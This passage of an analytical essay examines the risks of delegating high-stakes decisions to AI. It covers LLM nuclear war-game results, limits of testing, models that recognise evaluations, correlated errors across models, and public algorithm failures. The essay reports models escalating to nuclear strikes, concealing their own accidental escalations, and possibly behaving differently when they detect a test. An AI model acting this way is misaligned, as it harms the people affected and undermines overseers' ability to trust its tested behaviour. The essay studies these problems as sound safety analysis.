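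One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army and a risk-taking leader. Every turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both players moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The game scored each action between −95 and 1,000, but the players saw only descriptions of the actions. Whoever escalated further generally gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game.

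No player chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The mildest action anyone took was to return forces to the positions they held before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Players who backed down did so only by fighting less.

GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when a game had a deadline. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win, but in eleven of them one side won outright by building a big enough lead.

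| Model | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline | Reached "tactical use" or higher | Reached strategic threats or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The win–loss records exclude games between copies of the same model, while the percentages count both players in those games. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept signaling restraint, its opponents learned to exploit this, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it won three-quarters of its games. Against other models, it reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If those nine cases had been distributed at random among the twelve games, a split this uneven would have occurred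 about once in 55 tries. In one game over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn, reasoned that the alternative was certain defeat, launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

It is less clear that the deadline itself caused this. The games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the players' regime faced destruction, and in another, whoever hesitated faced annihilation and success required nuclear action. Payne concedes in a footnote that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but thinks the deadline is the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Applying the test of changing one detail, by running the same story with and without a deadline, would settle the question. Whatever the cause, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have approved it as cautious without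 seeing how differently it behaved under a deadline.

An average can hide large forecasting errors. Claude's forecasts were on average only 6 points too high on the ladder, but 6% of them were at least 200 points too low. In one game, Claude had almost won with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright.

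Payne made the models write their assessments before they chose, so that they couldn't invent reasons afterward. Payne acknowledges that this doesn't prove the reasons drove the choices. In one turn, Claude wrote that it might be underweighting the risks of escalation, then escalated to threatening cities.

### Unintended escalation and the 95% figure

Some of the escalation was accidental, caused by a random rule in the game rather than chosen by the models. Any action at the level of nuclear signaling or above had a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the escalation ladder, to imitate misheard orders and technical failures. This happened at least once in 18 of the 21 games (86%). Jacobs, in the TechSpot article *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, misread the 86% as showing that the models chose actions beyond what they had judged appropriate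 in their own reasoning.

The distinction between accidental and deliberate escalation matters most for the worst outcomes. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Those choices were still serious, one a final nuclear warning and the other a campaign of tactical strikes. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game.

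Players learned privately of their own accidents and were prompted to consider telling the other side. None did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Payne sees this as the human bias of attributing other people's behavior to their character rather than their circumstances. That may be too harsh on the opponents, who saw only the action. At least 85% of nuclear actions were intended, so assuming intent was usually correct. The players' failure to disclose their own accidents is more worrying.

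Press accounts are inconsistent about what the study's most quoted figure, 95%, measures. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opens with nuclear strikes in 95% of crises, but soon afterward gives 95% as the figure for nuclear signaling, which means alerts, threats and demonstrations. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the figure for signaling in its headline but quotes Payne giving 95% for tactical nuclear use.

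The paper contains both figures, and its other results support them. Each of the 21 games had two players, and the percentages by model show that 41 of the 42 players reached the signaling level. Both sides therefore signaled in 20 games, or 95%. Twenty games also reached the level that Payne calls tactical use. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, which never got past signaling. The paper also describes tactical use as less common than signaling, which is true when counting players instead of games, because only 32 of the 42 players reached that level.

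However, "tactical use" is a misleading name for the level. It includes everything from a limited nuclear strike upward, and at two of the higher steps a player only threatens to target major cities or to prepare a final strike. A player who went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would count as having used a nuclear weapon. So 95% is the share of games in which both sides signaled, and only an upper limit on the share in which anyone fired a nuclear weapon. Payne doesn't report the exact share of games with a nuclear firing.

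### Whether a game predicts real conduct

If a game rewards escalation with territory, a model that escalates may be reasoning well about the game. Its behavior is evidence of how it would act in a real crisis only if the causes of that behavior would also be present in the crisis.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, trace the behavior to the models' training data. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to accept a defeat or stop a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn a one-sided view. Panda and Reddie mainly object to treating such games as evidence about human leaders, and accept that we can learn about language models from them.

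League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the game instead. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute, and let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again when one side got extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when one side was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they admit that they can't tell whether their results differ from Payne's because of the goals or the free-form moves.

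An older result also suggests that the game's design matters. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found some form of escalation in all five models tested, but nuclear use was rare. The comparison is loose because the study used earlier models as well as a different game.

League and Dawson's explanation is not very reassuring, because a government that used an AI system in a crisis would also give it objectives, and probably a deadline. If explicit goals make a cautious AI adviser reckless, testers need to know before a minister relies on it.

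Models can also behave differently in a game than when asked a plain question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models played when the same decision was a move in a board game. Launching was always the winning move by design, so a launch in the game is weak evidence about a model's judgment. As Payne points out, nobody proposes to let language models launch nuclear weapons. They are more likely to be used for advice.

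Smaller tests may help predict how a model does in larger ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, found a correlation of 0.84 between 13 models' scores on small component tests and their failure rates in longer scenarios, though the longer scenarios were simulated too. Games are a good way to find unexpected failures and get clues about what triggers them, but a much worse way to estimate how often those failures would happen in real use.

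### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system goes through n trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run that long would happen less than one time in twenty.

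| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The top two rows use the exact formula, since 3/n is a little too high for small n. The dam system's whole record is eleven years without a flood, which shows only that the yearly chance of a flood is probably below 24%. Claude Sonnet 4 never started an all-out nuclear war in its 14 appearances in Payne's games, so its chance of starting one in a crisis of that kind is probably below 19%. Both bounds are far too high for irreversible decisions. If a system fails even once during testing, the tester needs more trials, about 474,000 to get the bound down to 1 in 100,000.

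High-stakes decisions are too rare to provide 300,000 real test cases. An authority that faced one every day would need 821 years, and most such decisions are much rarer than that. Computers can run 300,000 simulated cases in a reasonable time, but the trials have to be independent and representative, and they are usually neither.

Test cases aren't independent when they resemble each other. A tester who writes 30 scenarios and makes ten versions of each has 300 trials. If the system always treats the ten versions alike, the 300 trials give only as much information as 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%. For the same reason, eleven years of experience with thirty dams in the same weather doesn't amount to 330 independent years. Asking several models instead of one also adds less information than it seems to if they share errors.

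Making the tests representative of real cases is even harder. Suppose one real case in a thousand involves a twin storm, and the system gets all of those wrong and every other case right. Its real failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but if the tests include no twin storms, it will pass all of them, whether there are three hundred or three million. The records that testers draw on tend to lack the cases that make a decision high-stakes.

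Testing the rare case on purpose partly solves this problem. If the authority simulates 300 different twin storms and the system handles all of them, its failure rate during twin storms is probably below 1%. If twin storms come once in 200 years, the yearly chance of a flood from this cause is below 1 in 20,000. It would take about 60,000 years of ordinary weather to produce that many twin storms. This is by far the best use of a simulator, and it should have been routine for the dams. It works for dangers that someone has already thought of, provided the simulated storms behave like real ones and the estimate of once in 200 years is right. The dam system's designers would have used their own estimate, which was wrong.

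The 3/n bound ignores everything else known about a system, and a good theory of how the system reasons would justify far more confidence than clean trials alone. Engineers can certify a bridge from a few measurements, without driving 300,000 trucks over it, because they understand steel. Nobody yet has a comparable understanding of how today's language models reason, so a claim of a 1 in 100,000 failure rate after 300 clean trials rests almost entirely on what the tester believed beforehand.

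### Systems that recognize a test

Testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run cleaner during them. Repeating the same kind of test would not have exposed the problem, because the software would have detected those tests too.

Language models can often tell when they are being tested, even if nobody designed them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. A model that recognizes a test can behave differently in it, though recognition alone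 doesn't prove that it does. This could happen without any bad intent. For example, a model may have learned, from training that resembled exams, to check its work more carefully when a question looks like one from an exam.

Suppose a system recognizes 270 of 300 trials as tests and is careful in all of them. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't think it's being tested, so even if it passes those too, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%. The tester also doesn't know which 30 they were. If the system recognizes all 300, the trials give no bound on its failure rate in real use. Test results can also make a system look worse than it is, if it acts recklessly because it has recognized that the trial is only a game.

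Testers can make tests harder for a system to recognize by using real past cases and mixing tests into ordinary work. This works well for a system that answers letters or schedules buses, but it is much harder to do for decisions with catastrophic stakes, because real ones look almost as strange as invented ones. For example, a tester might well invent two record storms four days apart, so a system that behaves differently when tested might mistake real storms like these for a test.

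## How far one flaw would spread

Testing will miss some flaws, and the harm they do depends on how many decisions they affect. Institutions that make their own decisions each have their own weaknesses. If they all hand those decisions to one system, or to copies of it, they all acquire the same weaknesses. This changes the risk even when the average error rate stays the same. The evidence comes from probability theory, tests of language models, and three older automated systems that were not intelligent.

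### A thousand decisions

Suppose a thousand institutions each make one decision, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. The expected number of errors is 10, whether they decide independently or all follow one system. If they decide independently, the actual number will usually be close to 10, and the chance of more than 25 errors is about 1 in 64,000. If they all follow one system, there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are wrong.

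The shared system will usually look better, because at least one independent institution will make an error in practically every round of decisions, while someone who watched the shared system for 50 rounds would have a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes.

If each error does the same harm regardless of the others, expected harm is the same in both cases. But harm grows faster than the number of errors when they strain the same resources, as floods in thirty valleys would strain the rescue services, or when they make each other worse. A bank that fails alone can sell its assets to other banks. If hundreds fail together, there are few buyers left, and each failure weakens the banks still standing. A simple way to model this is to make the harm from each error proportional to the total number of errors, so that k errors do k × k = k² units of harm. For N institutions, each with a chance of error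 p,

expected harm = (Np)² + Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two institutions' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always wrong together.

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected errors | Expected harm | Equivalent number of independent institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 110 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 209 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,100 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4,070 | 2.5 |
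| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 |

The last column, N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ], is the number of independent institutions whose error rate would vary as much from round to round as that of N institutions with correlation ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the expected harm by ten. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.1 if 316 of the thousand institutions follow one system and the other 684 decide independently.

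The square rule is an assumption, and sometimes sharing a system is safer. If a thousand laboratories each hold a virus that could start a pandemic, an error at any one of them is enough to cause it. If each laboratory had an independent system with a 1% chance of failing, at least one would almost certainly fail, while a single shared system would have only a 1% chance of failing. Sharing is more dangerous when safeguards back each other up. Three independent checks that each fail 1% of the time will all fail together once in a million times, but three identical copies of one check will all fail together once in a hundred.

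A shared system can also make up for the added risk by being more accurate. If it errs once in 10,000 times, the square rule gives an expected harm of 1,000² ÷ 10,000 = 100 units, about the same as for independent institutions that err a hundred times as often. So where harm grows this way, a superintelligence would have to be about a hundred times as reliable as the people it replaced to match them. It might be that reliable, but confirming that error rate would take about 30,000 representative trials without an error.

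### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists call widespread reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop and can lose it to the same disease. The usual worry is a rare shock that hits every user at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without such a shock.

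In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other in random order. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice and loses the benefit of an independent ranking. A firm that uses the algorithm is also more likely to hire the best person, which leaves its rival with a weaker pool. Each firm may do better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but when both use it, the people they hire can be worse on average than if both had kept their evaluators.

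The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. They are about 4% of the total value of the hires in an example with three candidates, and about 0.2% in one with three firms and four candidates. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

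The loss also disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, because both firms then hire the best people available. A superintelligence would presumably be that accurate on ordinary cases, so this theorem is only a weak argument against relying on one. Rare failures shared by everyone who relies on the system are a more serious problem.

### Whether different language models err together

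The obvious remedy, giving different institutions different systems, works only if the systems make different mistakes. The available measurements are of language models, mostly from 2025 or earlier and mostly on multiple-choice questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. On 14,042 questions with four options, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options, pairs from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions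 both missed, though neither company has announced any connection between the models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the gap is error. In a related simulation, firms hired the best people when they used the newest models. These were more alike than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the similarity.

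In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for the fact that accurate models agree a lot by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. The team's measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

which is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its band from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

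This also makes it harder to use one model to check another. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for accuracy.

Some of the researchers who had raised the alarm about monoculture later questioned these results. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that both studies left out the difficulty of the questions. Two unrelated models will often fail together if some questions are hard for everyone, and will often pick the same wrong answer if it is a tempting one. Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a formula from educational testing,

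chance of a correct answer = Φ(a × θ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Most of the excess agreement then shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

But this correction can also hide real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the method treated whatever those models all got wrong as hard, so they no longer seemed alike. The similarity reappeared when the team added models from other companies. The team concluded that some monoculture was present in the larger dataset, where models clustered by developer and family, but couldn't tell whether there was any in the smaller one.

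If a thousand institutions are all wrong at once, the harm is the same whether the question was hard or their systems had similar training. But the cause matters when comparing AI with people. If human experts would fail on the same hard questions, replacing them with AI doesn't make errors more correlated.

There is less evidence on that comparison. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier work that Spiro cites. The 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors just because neither could predict anything. Spiro also checked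 whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT came out and found no clear sign that they had, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

Copies of one model tend to make the same errors more than different models do. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2, by the formula in the last column of the table. A market of ten copies was right 68% of the time, no better than a single model at 70%. These models erred on about three questions in ten, so the correlations may not hold for rare errors.

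Institutions could deliberately choose systems that differ from one another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so institutions need not give up accuracy to get diversity. Buying from several companies isn't enough, because the number of providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system that includes 21 AI agents for constructing portfolios, and warns that a shared model could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and adding mathematical methods that don't depend on a language model. The mathematical methods look like the better protection, because different language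 models often err together.

### Three systems that spread one flaw

The following systems provide evidence about how far a flaw can spread, and how long it can last, once many decisions depend on the flawed system. We can't infer from them how a superintelligence would reason, because they were far from superintelligent.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. It relied heavily on spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year. An expert who reported to the later royal commission explained in The Conversation that this assumes steady earnings, which students and casual workers often don't have. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months of work and claims benefits for the other six. The calculation assigns them A$1,000 of income every fortnight, including the fortnights when they earned nothing, and produces a debt they don't owe.

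The government raised these debts from July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Putting this right took much longer than stopping it. The New Daily (2026) reported that a court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026, almost eleven years after the first debts. Some victims had gone without food or taken their own lives.

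The Dutch childcare benefits scandal lasted longer, though software was only part of the cause. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) blames false fraud accusations against thousands of parents on an algorithm the tax office used to look for cheats. But the office also had a policy of reclaiming everything over small mistakes. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), it stopped parents' benefits between 2004 and 2019 and told them to repay all they had ever received, sometimes over the smallest errors. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

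The authorities badly underestimated the number of victims. *Nearly 2000 families hit by flawed tax office fraud campaign* (Dutch News, 2020) reported that an official committee first recommended compensation for some 300 families, then raised the figure to about 1,800. By the deadline at the end of 2023, 68,376 people had come forward, and the government had recognized 33,335 of them as victims (Dutch News, 2024). The true number is still in dispute. NL Times (2026) reported claims by unnamed sources that 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The government had assumed that its records of letters to parents were incomplete, so it believed parents who said they never got one.

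The third case is an American algorithm that helped health systems choose which patients should get extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that it predicted patients' future costs instead of how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on treating them, and the algorithm rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to slides about the study that SCAN Health Plan published, health systems applied this software to 70 million patients a year, and similar products to perhaps 150 to 200 million.

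The algorithm predicted costs accurately, so testing its predictions would not have revealed the flaw. Buying from a competitor would not necessarily have helped either, because using cost as a stand-in for need was common across the industry. Many separate health systems used such scores, so there is no single date when the flaw was corrected.

### Whether one system is easier to audit and repair

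Defenders of a shared system can reply that it needs only one audit, while a thousand institutions with different flaws would each need their own. Auditors can examine the single system much more thoroughly, and one repair fixes every copy.

The health-risk algorithm supports this reply. Researchers could measure its bias because it scored every patient in the same way. The same bias would have been much harder to detect among thousands of doctors making separate judgments, and harder still to correct. Independent errors can also go on for decades because they form no pattern that people would notice.

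How effective the audit must be depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If every error does the same harm, any audit that prevents some of the shared system's errors makes it safer than equally accurate institutions without audits. Under the square rule, the expected harm without audits is 10,000 units for the shared system and 110 for the institutions, so the shared system's audit would have to prevent about 99% of its failures to make it as safe as they are. That would be hard to achieve with a superintelligence, because people may not be able to follow its reasoning.

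Robodebt was about as easy to audit as a system can be, since its flaw, income averaging, was simple arithmetic. A judge found that the scheme's failures should have been obvious to senior public servants (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*). But finding a flaw doesn't fix it unless someone with authority acts. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme continued until 2019 despite several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging.

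Repairing the system also doesn't undo the harm it has already done. In 2025, a committee warned that fully compensating the Dutch parents could take 15 to 20 years, according to NL Times' *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (2025). Some of the relief added to the harm. About 100,000 victims asked to pause their debts in 2021, and Dutch News' *Families in tax office scandal “shocked” by repayment demands* (2026) reported that thousands later received demands for debts that had grown with interest.

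A practical compromise is to keep some independent decision-makers. Suppose 900 of the thousand institutions follow the shared system and 100 decide similar cases for themselves. When the system is wrong, about 99 of the 100 will disagree with it, which is hard to miss if anyone compares the results. This helps only if the comparison comes before the harm is irreversible and people don't dismiss the disagreement because the system is usually right. In Australia, the tribunals provided such independent judgment, but the government kept issuing the debts.

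## How to decide whether delegation is worth its risk

Delegating to a system can still be worth the risk when it has a widespread flaw that testing missed, because the people who would otherwise decide have flaws too. Someone with no medical training does better with an imperfect doctor than with none. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal model of when delegation is worth its risk. The paper illustrates the model with hypothetical boxes of money and includes no measurements of any AI system.

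In the model, a principal chooses whether to delegate a decision to an agent. The choice depends on the agent's accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its values (how closely they match the principal's) and its reach (the options open to it, not how many people follow it). The dam system shares the authority's values and is very accurate about everything except twin storms.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) recounts Dessein's 2002 argument, from economics, that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Aghion and Tirole had earlier distinguished formal authority from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A system that chooses which options managers see can therefore hold real authority even if the managers sign every decision. Herrmann and colleagues object that the older models assume the principal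 knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. In their model, the principal can only assign probabilities to what the agent believes and wants.

### Total trust

Suppose the agent has the same aims as the principal and faces the same decisions, so that only their beliefs differ. The principal should hand over every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" the agent. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, introduced this condition and proved that it is equivalent to being willing to delegate everything. It says that if the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she will expect it to be at least t too:

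E_principal[X | E_agent[X] ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

E is an expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The condition is hard to meet because it covers every quantity, from tomorrow's rainfall to the cost of a flood.

Suppose the dam system estimates that keeping the reservoirs full brings a benefit of $94 million a year. An engineer thinks there is an even chance that this estimate overlooks the clustering of storms, in which case keeping them full would lose $200 million a year. After learning the estimate, the engineer expects a yearly loss of $53 million, the average of the two figures. This engineer doesn't totally trust the system, even if they would accept its estimates of everything else.

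A single exception like this is enough to rule out delegating every decision. Suppose that when you learn an expert values an option at 10 or more, you expect it to be worth only 8. If the choice is between that option and a fixed payment of just under 10, the expert will take the option whenever it values the option at 10 or more, and you expect to lose almost 2 each time. Otherwise it will take the payment, which you could have taken yourself. So you would rather make this decision yourself. The reverse, that total trust makes every decision safe to delegate, is harder to prove.

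### Delegating one kind of decision

Most trust is limited to particular subjects. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. A principal who delegates only decisions that depend on rain needs to trust only the agent's estimates about rain.

Delegating can be worthwhile even when you disagree with some of the forecaster's estimates. *Local trust*, a LessWrong post based on the same work, describes a forecaster who is slightly overconfident. When she says the chance of rain is 75%, you think it is 70%, but across all the days when she says 75% or more, you expect rain 75% of the time. Without her forecast, you would say 40%. Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays $1 if it rains. On your own, you would never buy it. She would buy it whenever she said 75% or more, so you expect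 to get 75 cents back for every 72 she spends. She will buy some tickets that you would have refused after hearing her forecast, but letting her decide is still better than deciding without her. If there is time, it would be better still to hear her forecast and then decide for yourself.

Herrmann and colleagues also prove a condition that must hold for a principal to delegate every decision to an agent whose values may differ from hers. The agent must prefer whichever action she would prefer if she knew exactly what the agent believes and wants. If they disagreed about even one pair of actions, someone could construct a decision between those two actions that mattered only if the agent had exactly those beliefs and aims. The agent would choose wrongly whenever the decision mattered, so she would lose by delegating it.

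The paper argues from this that full automation may be inadvisable even with capable systems. That conclusion is a little strong, because the proof assumes the principal might face any combination of actions, including very contrived ones. A principal that will only ever face a few hundred kinds of decision could delegate all of them without meeting the theorem's condition. Still, the theorem does mean that showing a system is trustworthy about most things isn't enough to justify handing over everything.

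### Comparing losses and gains

For limited delegation, Herrmann and colleagues compare how well the principal and the agent would do on average. Each problem is a gamble that the decider can accept or reject. Accepting a losing gamble and rejecting a winning one both count as losses. The score is

score = expected losses − expected gains,

and the principal should delegate if the agent's score, on the problems the agent would face, is no higher than her own score on the problems she would face.

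In the paper's first example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance. Alice, the principal, can open it and receive whatever it holds, or leave it shut and receive nothing. The contents average 2, so she always opens it. Bob, the agent, first learns one value that the box does not hold. But he is equally likely to overvalue every result of opening the box by 4 or to undervalue every result by 3.

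| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | Bob without distortion | Bob shifted by +4 | Bob shifted by −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves shut |
| 8 | −1.0 | Leaves shut | Opens | Leaves shut |
| **Average result for Alice** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

Without distortion, Bob's information is worth 0.33 to Alice. The upward shift makes him open every box, as she would have done anyway, and the downward shift makes him too timid. Since the two shifts are equally likely, delegating to him yields 1.92 on average. This is less than Alice would get on her own, so she should decide for herself.

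The paper reaches the same conclusion, but its printed total for Bob's gains, 32/12, doesn't match its table. The gains in the table add up to 43/12, or 33/12 if declining a bad box doesn't count as a gain. Bob's losses are 21/12, so his score (losses minus gains) is −1.83 or −1.0 instead of the printed −0.92. Lower scores are better, so Alice's −2.0 is still better than Bob's score and the paper's conclusion holds.

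In other cases, the answer can depend on whether declining a bad box counts as a gain. Under the paper's formal definition it doesn't, so Bob's score without distortion is −1.83, which is worse than Alice's −2.0. Under the rule, Alice should therefore not delegate to Bob, even though he shares her aims, knows more than she does and would earn her more. The definition penalizes a missed prize twice, by counting it as a loss and by leaving it out of the gains. Comparing average results avoids this problem.

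The averages also contradict another of the paper's examples, meant to show that misalignment can help. This time the box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Alice would leave it shut. Bob gives less weight to large amounts and charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire him because his caution protects her from the −400. But the choices in their table earn her only about $23 on average, less than his $50 fee, so she would do better to leave the box shut. A Bob who valued money exactly as she does would earn her about $29.

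In the first example, Alice should delegate if she thinks there is at least a 20% chance that Bob has no distortion. The model does not include a way to estimate that chance.

### When the agent has more options

A more capable agent can also do things the principal can't. To isolate this difference, Herrmann and colleagues give Alice and Bob the same beliefs and values but make Bob able to open more of the boxes. Each gets one random box from those they can open, and opens it if its contents average zero or more.

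| Box contents | Average | Decision | Within reach of |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2.0 | Open | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Bob |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | Open | Bob |

Alice averages 0.67 and Bob averages 1.9, so she should delegate to him even though he reasons no better than she does. She could pay him up to 1.23 per box. The paper acknowledges that reach can also make things much worse if the extra options are bad, but it doesn't work through a case.

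The following extension is not from the paper. Suppose Bob overrates every box by 5, and can also open a sixth box holding −30, 6 or 12, which averages −4. Alice, who averages 0.67 by herself, would get these results from him:

| | Five boxes | Six boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob values every box correctly | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Bob overrates every box by 5 | 1.57 | 0.64 |

With only the bias, Bob opens one bad box but still does far better than Alice. With only the extra option, he sees that the sixth box is a bad bet and leaves it shut. With both, he opens the sixth box, and his average falls just below hers. The numbers were chosen to make Bob fall behind, but the pattern is general. An error that did little harm when the agent had few options can do a lot of harm when it has more, because some of the new options look good only to someone who makes that error. This harm would not show up in the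 agent's record from before it had the new options.

The size of the bias also matters. If Bob overrated every box by 3, he would still leave the sixth box shut and average 1.31. If he could pick his box instead of getting one at random, overrating them all equally would do no harm, because the box of fives would still look best. For an agent that can choose, errors that favor particular options are more dangerous, as the optimizer's curse shows.

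### Ideal agents and known probabilities

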